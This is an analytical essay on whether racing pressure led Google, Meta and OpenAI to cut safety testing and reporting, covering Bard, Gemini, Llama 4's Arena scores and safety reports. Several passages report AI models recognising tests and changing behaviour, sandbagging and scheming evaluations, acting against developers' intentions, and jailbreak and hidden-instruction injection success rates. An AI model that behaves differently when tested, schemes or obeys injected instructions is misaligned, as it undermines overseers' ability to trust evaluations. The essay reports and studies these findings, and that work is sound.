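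Google asked employees to test Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, before the public launch in March 2023. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that Bard's advice on how to land a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. The next month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google released Bard soon afterwards as an "experiment". Employees said the company's leaders expected the public to forgive an experiment's shortcomings.

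Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The people who overruled the evaluation may have been right about the product. Passing a disputed decision to senior managers is also a normal part of review, so the overruled evaluation would be fairly weak evidence by itself. It is stronger alongside the fairness scores, because Google discussed lowering its own threshold in December and then launched in March against its reviewers' advice. Employees responsible for safety and ethics also said the company had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products.

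But Google's ethics work was in trouble before ChatGPT. The company had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute about the team's research. More than a dozen current and former employees called their removal a turning point. One former employee said managers had routinely discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work". Ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Cost-cutting also did some damage. When Google and Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance.

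So Google's weak ethics team can't be blamed wholly on OpenAI. Google's release policy did change after ChatGPT. The company had kept its chatbot away from most of the public, but within four months it launched one over its reviewers' objections. That timing, with no change of owner or chief executive, fits claim (a) well.

The episode also suggests that a conglomerate division may be less financially secure than it appears. Google could pay its AI researchers in 2023 whether or not Bard succeeded, but the money came from its search business, which ChatGPT threatened. Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices. Even a rich parent company can become less patient when a rival threatens its source of income.

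### First place without a model card

Two years later, Google went from behind to first within weeks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a Google model from 5 February 2025 scored 135, while an OpenAI model from the previous December scored 141. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched on 25 March, scored 144 and ranked first of the 99 models tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)*. It also led the Arena ranking by more than 40 points. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* calls this the second-biggest jump by a top model in the ranking's history. The advantage was still fairly modest, since a 40-point lead on Arena's scale means that users would prefer the stronger model in about 56% of comparisons.

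Google published no model card with it. TIME, Fortune and the campaign group PauseAI, in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, reported what followed:

- **25 March:** Google released the model as "experimental". Within days it extended access to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, because it wanted the model in people's hands "asap".
- **2 April:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming".
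- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card, 22 days after the launch. It said little about safety tests and did not mention outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.
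- **Late June:** Google published a longer technical report.

Google had used the "experimental" label this way before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its public list of these documents, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released that model "as an experimental model only". Google gave Bard a similar label in 2023. It may have picked up the habit while it was behind and kept it once it was ahead, much as Barkett and colleagues would expect.

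The 17-page card did contain real results. Google found significant improvements in areas including hacking, but judged them not yet dangerous. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, records Google's conclusions that the model was below the company's danger thresholds for autonomy and for the reasoning needed for deception. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the card had two pages on general safety tests, eight on severe risks and half a page on external testing.

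Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, offered two possible explanations for the delay, Fortune reported. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model more widely. If the tests were unfinished, Google took a risk to release its model sooner, but if they were finished, withholding the results saved it very little time and the lapse was in transparency. Google says it had run the tests.

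### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and the other companies that signed the commitments had agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment.

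A spokesperson replied that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

The lawmakers have a better case that Google broke its word on outside testing than on the model card. The Seoul commitments required public reporting but set no deadline for it, and PauseAI itself says only that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. The promise to explain the role of outsiders was more specific. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google failed to answer direct questions in April about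 whether the UK or US government institute had tested the model. Google did not answer the question about the UK until August.

Google's defence that the release was experimental is hard to accept for a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

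Nolan and Kahn also report that Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. They do not say whether this was before the models' release, so it is unclear whether the late access in 2025 was a step back from earlier practice. Google's promises to outsiders were loose. In a 2025 report to the OECD, it wrote that it "may use" additional external evaluators if it needed their expertise.

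Claim (a) alone does not predict this lapse, because Google was in first place. Claim (b) does, because Google led by only three points on Epoch's index. However, Google must have planned the launch and chosen its tests while its released models were still behind, so it may have decided to release quickly because it was behind, even though the new model then took the lead. The weeks of silence afterwards are harder to explain this way, because by then Google was in the lead and could have published at any time.

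OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, according to TIME. A division of a conglomerate and an independent lab therefore had the same delay in the same season, which does not support the funding explanation. Nolan and Kahn suggest a political reason that applied to both companies. The Trump administration had promised lighter regulation and rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI, so developers had less to fear from officials if their reports were late.

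### Gemini 3 and the safety framework

Google did better with its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card on 18 November 2025, and Mowshowitz noted that the card and safety results came with the public release, whereas Gemini 2.5 users had waited about a month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. In a separate report on severe risks, Google DeepMind explained how it had used published research, case studies and expert surveys to look for scenarios in which the model could meaningfully help someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain. Mowshowitz was still disappointed that Google did not name the outside organisations that had tested the model.

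Google was probably level with or ahead of its rivals at that point, since OpenAI reacted with alarm to Gemini 3. If so, its position in November was much the same as in late March. Its owner was also the same, so neither race position nor funding source explains the improvement. The public criticism between those months is a more likely cause, and lawmakers had asked for a timetable in their letter less than three months earlier.

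The separate report followed Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Google tests for these levels throughout a model's life and plans safeguards to apply when a model reaches one. The first version, published in May 2024, was the third such framework from a frontier AI company. Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

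*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, considers it an improvement overall. The new version added another set of capability levels, called TCLs. It also raised the security Google requires against misuse, with new measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But the analysis calls the governance section thin and points out that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment. Google commits to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

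Google did not tighten every rule. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it was one of four developers that had retreated from promises to pause. Security measures and promises to pause address different risks, and a company that cares a lot about thieves and attackers may still be unwilling to let its rivals get ahead.

### Behind again, then first with Gemini 4

By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. It had kept releasing smaller, cheaper models called Flash while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead with larger ones (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). In May Pichai said the next major model would arrive in June. Most observers expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that model never came out.

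If claim (a) is right, Google would probably have rushed that model to the public. Google held it back, possibly out of caution but perhaps for other reasons. Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind had contributed to the delay, and a delay is not evidence of caution if the model wasn't good enough to sell. Google also kept publishing model cards, which is somewhat better evidence. Its list has entries for four successive Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, although it does not show how thorough the tests were.

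On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which Mills called a potentially "massive catch-up". Google said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, and International Business Times UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) described the two as level. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests, but Google denied this. Google therefore had impatient customers and a model that could plausibly end months of embarrassment.

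Google nonetheless gave Argon first to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they received it through Google's Fairwind Program and could use it without guardrails. According to Google, Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. An attacker could use that ability just as effectively as a defender, so a head start lets defenders find and repair some flaws before the model is widely available. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process and said it would widen access after more testing.

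The head start lasted 13 days. Google made Argon generally available on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The same day, Google updated the model card and its safety researchers published a post about the precautions, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In 2025, Google had given free users access to Gemini 2.5 Pro within days and published its model card afterwards.

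On 28 October Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google again gave cyber defenders access first. The company reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, and that serious alerts about the model acting against its developers' intentions had fallen by almost 80% in internal coding tests.

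Google's list of model cards had no entry for Carbon in early November, although it included a card for another model dated 5 November. This is not clearly a lapse, because Google's promise concerns public releases and it had launched Carbon only to a selected group. It would be a lapse if Google opened the model to everyone and still published nothing.

### How the safety reports compare

Google released Bard four months before it promised at the White House to publish safety reports, so a fair comparison of the documents starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

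| Model | Google's position at release | Safety reporting | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | First, with a narrow lead | Short card after 22 days, 17 pages after 34 | UK institute had access only after release; Google named other testers in August |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Probably level or ahead | Card and safety results at release | Testers unnamed at release |
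| Gemini 4 Argon (September and October 2026) | Catching up, roughly level | More than 90 pages, published in October | Separate sections for three kinds of misuse |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much more than the 2025 card. It has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. One section examines whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Google also assessed how much AI is speeding up AI research. It concluded that some parts of the work are becoming automated but found "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

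The report is much longer than the 2025 card, but the share devoted to independent external testing has grown only slightly, from about 3% (half a page) to about 4% (roughly four pages out of more than 90). Those four pages are divided about equally among a general section and one each on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google's assessment of whether Argon had reached its loss-of-control thresholds has no such section, although a developer might particularly want a second opinion on this risk.

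Length is also a crude measure of care, because Argon can do more than Gemini 2.5 Pro could and so needs more testing, and because a developer can fill many pages with weak arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of one Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them from people. The reviewers found substantive new problems that affected how far the argument could be applied. They also warn that developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicts of interest.

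Google deserves credit for publishing an argument detailed enough for outsiders to find its flaws. But the review is a reason not to treat a long report as proof of safety.

### Whether being behind made Google reckless

Google's conduct in 2022 and 2023 is good evidence that falling behind can make a developer take more risk. Its conduct in 2026 is good evidence that this does not always happen, even at the same company under the same owner. When Google fell behind again, it released its catch-up model in stages and reported on it at greater length than it had on the leading model it released in March 2025.

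Being behind may still lead a developer to take more risks, but if so, another factor had a stronger effect in 2026. Several factors could have done this.

Laws are one obvious explanation. California's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework took effect in January 2026, although New York's does not apply until January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers to carry out and document safety tests, as ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes. A long report in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of Google's own priorities than the same report would have been in 2023. The law explains the staged release less well, since the US government's pre-release process was voluntary.

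The models had also become more dangerous. Bard's mistakes could hurt a user who trusted its advice, while Argon could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. In mathematical models of a race, developers take precautions because a disaster would hurt them too, and Google would have suffered badly if criminals had used its new model in a major attack. Google may have been willing to take more risk than a developer with a comfortable lead, but still been more careful than in 2023 because the possible harm was so much greater.

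Experience probably helped as well. In early 2023 Google had voluntary ethics reviews and a demoralised team. By late 2026 it had used its safety framework for more than two years, and its staff had written reports on several models. Each new report causes less delay once people know how to produce it, so a company that is behind gives up less by being careful.

Rivals may have made restraint easier for Google. Shortly before Argon's launch, OpenAI said it was scrapping a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems, according to Mills. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players' choices depended more on what their rival had just done than on whether they were behind. The rival Google was chasing in 2026 had just withdrawn a model, whereas in 2023 Google was chasing one that was rapidly releasing chatbots to the public.

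Laws, danger and experience all increased over the period, so they could hide an effect of race position in any comparison across several years. Shorter periods are more informative, because these slower changes have less time to matter:

- Between November 2022 and March 2023, Google fell behind and became much less cautious about releases. This supports claim (a).
- Between March and November 2025, its position was probably similar at the two launches, but its reporting improved. Position does not explain this.
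- Between 30 September and 28 October 2026, it went from catching up to first place and used the same kind of restricted release both times. A change in position made no visible difference.

The last comparison is less decisive than it looks. Google may have been under nearly the same pressure on both dates, because Argon was already about level with the best rival model and Carbon led by only one point. It also seems unlikely that a company would design a new release process in four weeks.

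The funding explanation does no better, because Alphabet's ownership did not change and so can't account for the difference between 2023 and 2026. Alphabet's wealth may have allowed Google to go most of a year without a new flagship and then hold Argon back, which would support the optimistic version of the explanation. But Google was not patient in 2023, when it had the same wealth, and OpenAI was able to scrap a model without a rich parent.

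Rank alone also doesn't capture how Google's situation differed between 2022 and 2026, the two periods when it was behind. In 2022, a small company suddenly launched a product that might replace search, the business that paid for everything else at Google, and Google had no consumer chatbot to answer it. In 2026, Google was already an established AI developer with a series of cheaper models on the market, and was late with an expensive one. If this difference explains why Google behaved so differently, then the size and suddenness of the threat matter more than how many places a developer has fallen, and a conglomerate division is most likely to cut corners when a rival's AI endangers its parent's main source of income.

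## Meta: Llama 4's benchmark scores and the superintelligence hiring drive

Meta pays for its AI models with the profits of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its co-founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has controlled it throughout. Unlike Google, it had no lead to protect in 2025 or 2026, so its case tests claim (a), about laggards, with little interference from claim (b). Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. The Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them.

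### Behind DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Meta's next models, Llama 4, came out slightly late, on Saturday 5 April. Huang and Palazzolo's *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* attributes the delay to "snags". Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training.

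Meta's own comparisons give a rough idea of the gap. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Maverick as comparable to DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding, and V3 lacks R1's extra reasoning. Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. But according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an early version of Behemoth fell behind R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So Meta's best model, which the public could not yet use, was weaker than R1, which DeepSeek, a much smaller company, had been giving away for more than two months.

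Meta is therefore behind, though probably close enough to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that such a competitor will gamble on safety if it resents losing enough.

### The score and the model behind it

In its launch post, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", the website now called Arena. The score put Maverick second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different one.

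Meta did not completely hide the difference, since it used the word "experimental". But in the same sentence Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, so a reader could easily have assumed that the high score belonged to the cheap model on offer.

Arena responded within days in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the downloadable version of the model to the site and tightened its rules. It wrote that Meta's reading of the old rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

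By 12 April, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025). The fall from second place exaggerates the difference in ability, because many models on the list had nearly the same score. The Decoder also noted that an older Chinese model ranked above widely used Anthropic models. Still, the two rankings show how much a developer could gain by tuning a model for Arena's voters.

Critics also made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven performance to other companies' services, which still needed adjustment because Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready". His denial does not resolve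 Arena's complaint, because a developer can keep test questions out of its training data and still advertise a score from a model it isn't releasing.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena just before the launch. Meta's total was 43 when versions on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images were included. The paper found 10 private versions from Google in the first three months of 2025, and one from the start-up Reka. A developer could see how each version scored and make only one public.

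This practice inflates scores because a measured score depends partly on luck. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good on average and their measured scores follow a bell curve. The best of the 27 will score about two standard deviations above the average. By publishing only that score, the developer gains 20 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, and 100 points if it is 50.

The size of the gain therefore depends on how widely the scores vary, and the study is inconsistent on this. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't come from the same spread of scores, since more versions should produce a bigger gain.

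LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new users vote. It also denies favouring large companies, saying that its rules let any developer test several versions and have been public since March 2024. It did promise that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

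Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models to users less often than rivals' models. They disclose this. They also ran a real experiment, which is more convincing than the simulation:

- They submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is just noise.
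- They submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena's reply is convincing about the identical copies, because the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate. But a difference between two distinct versions may be real and could last. Arena considers that harmless, since private testing helps a developer find its best model. Users benefit, however, only if the developer then releases that model, and the Maverick that people could download was not the one that ranked second. Willison also objects that developers who can keep failed attempts secret have an incentive to game the ranking.

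Meta was behind and ran the most private tests, but this fits claim (a) only weakly, because a company about to launch a model has more candidates to compare than other companies do. Google also tested several versions. The bonus Arena estimates is too small to explain Google's 40-point lead that March, but the bonus in the simulation might be large enough. Google also ranked first on Epoch AI's index, which did not depend on votes.

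### Llama 4's missing test results

An inflated Arena score misleads customers but does not make a model more dangerous. Like the false profit figures that Harris and Bromiley studied, the Maverick episode suggests that falling behind can tempt a company to mislead people, which is different from cutting safety work.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 is closer to the question. The text in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives exact scores on more than a dozen capability benchmarks. It also describes three kinds of safety test:

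- Meta used tests designed by experts to check whether Llama 4 could help someone plan or carry out an attack with chemical or biological weapons.
- It tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks or exploit weaknesses in software.
- A team of experts checked whether the model could produce material that endangers children.

Meta published no scores for any of them. It did state that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, but it stated no such conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. Stanford's researchers gave Meta scores of zero for disclosing the results of its risk tests, naming outside organisations that had tested the model before release, and showing how well its safeguards worked.

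None of this shows that Meta skipped a test. Meta had published a safety framework in February 2025, two months before the launch. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* summarises the process, in which Meta models threats and tests for catastrophic risks before deciding who may use a model. Meta's leaders could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. If they followed this process, the lapse was in transparency.

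The framework may also have required so little that Meta could comply without doing much. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) liked that Meta defined its thresholds by the harm that could result, which no other company did. But they thought Meta had set the threshold for adding safeguards too high, and they could not tell who had the authority to decide.

Missing test results matter more for an open-weight model because Meta can't recall downloaded copies and users can remove the safeguards. In the model card, Meta told developers to do their own safety testing before building products on Llama 4. But open weights also let outside researchers examine the model without permission, so Meta was less able to hide a danger than a developer that keeps its model on its own servers.

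### Looser rules for what the models may say

According to the model card, Meta also put "great emphasis" on making Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests, and it removed "preachy" language. It suggested standing instructions under which the model should not refuse questions about politics and social issues, and may be disrespectful when a user asks it to say something rude. Meta reported that refusals on disputed political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4.

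Meta argues that a model should help people understand both sides of an issue without passing judgment. That is a reasonable aim, and refusing a harmless question protects nobody. The change would be cutting corners on safety only if Meta had also loosened protections against serious harm to make the model more popular, and the refusal figures don't show that it did.

In early 2024, The Information reported that senior leaders at Meta thought the safeguards on Llama 2 made it appear too "safe", because it avoided anything contentious. Meta declined to comment. Its managers therefore wanted looser rules about a year before DeepSeek released R1, which weakens an explanation that starts with DeepSeek. Meta was already behind OpenAI, so race position could still have played a part, but so could users' complaints that the product was unhelpful.

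### The new laboratory

After April, Meta postponed Llama 4 Behemoth until the autumn or later because engineers saw little improvement over earlier models, according to investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025). Eleven of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama had left. Executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and considered reorganising it.

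In 2025 Meta created a research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, as its chief AI officer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta has spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the unit.

Performance-feedback theory predicts this response from a large firm that, like the biggest Japanese shipbuilders, falls below its target but is in no danger of failing. But Meta was risking its own money, and hiring expensive researchers does not in itself make a model unsafe. The danger to safety is indirect, because a chief executive who has spent billions on a laboratory needs it to produce something soon. If that pressure led to corner-cutting, there should have been signs of it in the laboratory's first model.

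### Muse Spark's safety report

Meta launched that model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about a year after Llama 4. The same day it published a revised safety framework, which it described as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

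Meta seems to have published its full safety report after launching Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, and Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* calls it "upcoming". Google had taken 22 days to publish a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's report describes tests that it ran before release, so the delay affected outsiders' ability to check the release decision more than the decision itself.

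The report is far more informative than the Llama 4 card.

| | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Anyone could download it | Meta kept the weights |
| Chemical and biological tests | Described, without results | Scores on more than ten tests, compared with rivals |
| Cyberattack tests | One-sentence conclusion | Scores on several tests, with a risk rating |
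| Loss of control | Not among the critical risks | Separate chapter |
| Outside testers | Undisclosed | Apollo Research named |

Meta concluded that without safeguards Muse Spark would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Under its framework, it could release the model only once it had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse. In Meta's tests, the finished model refused 98% of one set of dangerous biology questions, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

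Attackers who could adapt over several messages got past Muse Spark's safeguards 44.6% of the time, which was worse than GPT-5.4 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%) but much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (81.7%). The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark identified evaluations as tests more often than any model Apollo had previously tested. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than with real users. Meta investigated and found signs of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

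A company hiding problems to catch up would be unlikely to have published these numbers. But Meta judged its own model, and whether 44.6% is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion.

Muse Spark was fairly easy to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading, a weakness that has become more important since. It failed 11.7% of the time on one such test, while three rival models failed 3% or less. Meta called this part of the report "forward-looking" because users could not yet connect the model to outside tools that an attacker might exploit. Six months later, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models yet and promoted them as personal and professional agents. Meta outlined safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Whether those safeguards work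 well is a better test of Meta's caution than anything in the April report.

Meta has continued to report in detail on at least some later models. It wrote a separate safety report for a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers an update, is more than 100 pages long.

Outside reviewers noticed the improvement but still graded Meta poorly. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index gave it a D (1.06 out of 4.3). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the following July, gave it a D+ (1.32) and moved it up from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers credited Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks, but they wanted measurable thresholds and an audit of whether it follows its framework. They also criticised it for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement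 agreement. Although Meta reported more about its tests, it was one of the four companies that had weakened or dropped their promises to pause if tests went badly.

### Why the reporting improved while Meta was behind

Meta was still behind in 2026, though perhaps by less than before. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard, Fortune (2026) reported. By November, Meta could claim a lead in a narrower respect, since no model on the Artificial Analysis index both scored higher than its small Muse Ember and cost less per task, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

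Meta's reporting improved with the new laboratory's first model, when the company was trying to recover from a year of embarrassment and had strong reasons to hurry. That timing is hard to explain by claim (a), which would require Meta to have become more careful as it caught up. Google also reported more in 2026, while it was behind, than it had in 2025. California's law on safety frameworks, which took effect in January 2026, applied to both companies and is a simpler explanation. The new laboratory also had its own preparedness team.

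Meta's long-standing belief in open weights accounts for part of its conduct in 2025. It had been releasing Llama models to the public for two years, so giving away Llama 4 was normal and can't count as a reckless response to DeepSeek. But Meta still kept Muse Spark proprietary, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls a "clean break" from Llama. Zuckerberg has promised that the Muse family will include new open models. Whatever Meta's reason, keeping the weights private after Llama 4 made its release safer in one respect, because it can't monitor users who run a model on their own computers.

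Zuckerberg's control explains the size and speed of the hiring drive better than race position does. Most chief executives could not spend billions on a new laboratory so soon after a failure. He had already spent billions on virtual reality, partly because the company had missed its chance to own a mobile phone platform. He is also less exposed to the takeover bids that are supposed to cause amoral drift. But his control of Meta had not changed when it published almost nothing about Llama 4's dangers, so it cannot explain why Meta's reporting changed.

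Meta's wealth mattered most after Llama 4 failed. Meta could go a year between flagship models and pay for a new laboratory in the meantime, while an independent lab with the same record might have lost its investors. The optimistic funding explanation predicts this patience, but Meta used it mainly to build a better model. Meta had the same wealth in April 2025, when it did not publish the results of tests it had already run, although doing so would have cost almost nothing.

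## OpenAI: a leader whose rivals closed the gap

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a comparable model. Two years later Google had overtaken it. OpenAI relied on investors and customers throughout, so its type of funding stayed the same while its lead shrank. Under claim (b), it should have become less careful, like the leader in the Armstrong model, whose safety level falls as its lead shrinks. OpenAI did cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. But tests also became cheaper to run in those years, and OpenAI needed much more money.

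### One week for GPT-4o

In late 2023 OpenAI set up a preparedness team to test its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to use the new procedure. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and that testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. One person said, "We basically failed at the process."

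A member of the preparedness team gave a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had booked human evaluators in several cities and rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. In April, executives had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

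The fallback plan deserves some credit, because it meant a bad result could have changed what the public received. But the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. Reviewers in a hurry are more likely to miss a dangerous result.

If the team finished its tests, OpenAI did not clearly cut corners in the hurried week. Still, the team member admitted that it was "just not the best way to do it", and OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future, a commitment its later conduct can be judged by.

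Plaintiffs have since alleged in court that OpenAI chose the launch date to get ahead of Google. That would be direct evidence for claim (b), but it is only an allegation. The people who spoke to the Washington Post said only that OpenAI's leaders had set the date. Rushing may also have been a habit by then. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned three months before the launch, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

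### Days for o3

Google had taken first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time OpenAI was preparing to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that article, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

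Testers had up to six months with GPT-4. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a person familiar with the testing said it uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in. Testers with only a few days would not have got that far. But later teams could start from what the GPT-4 testers had learned, while the GPT-4 testers had to work out what to look for.

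How much time a test needs depends on its type:

- **Automated tests** put a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model, and software scores the answers. They take a long time to build but can be quick to repeat on the next model.
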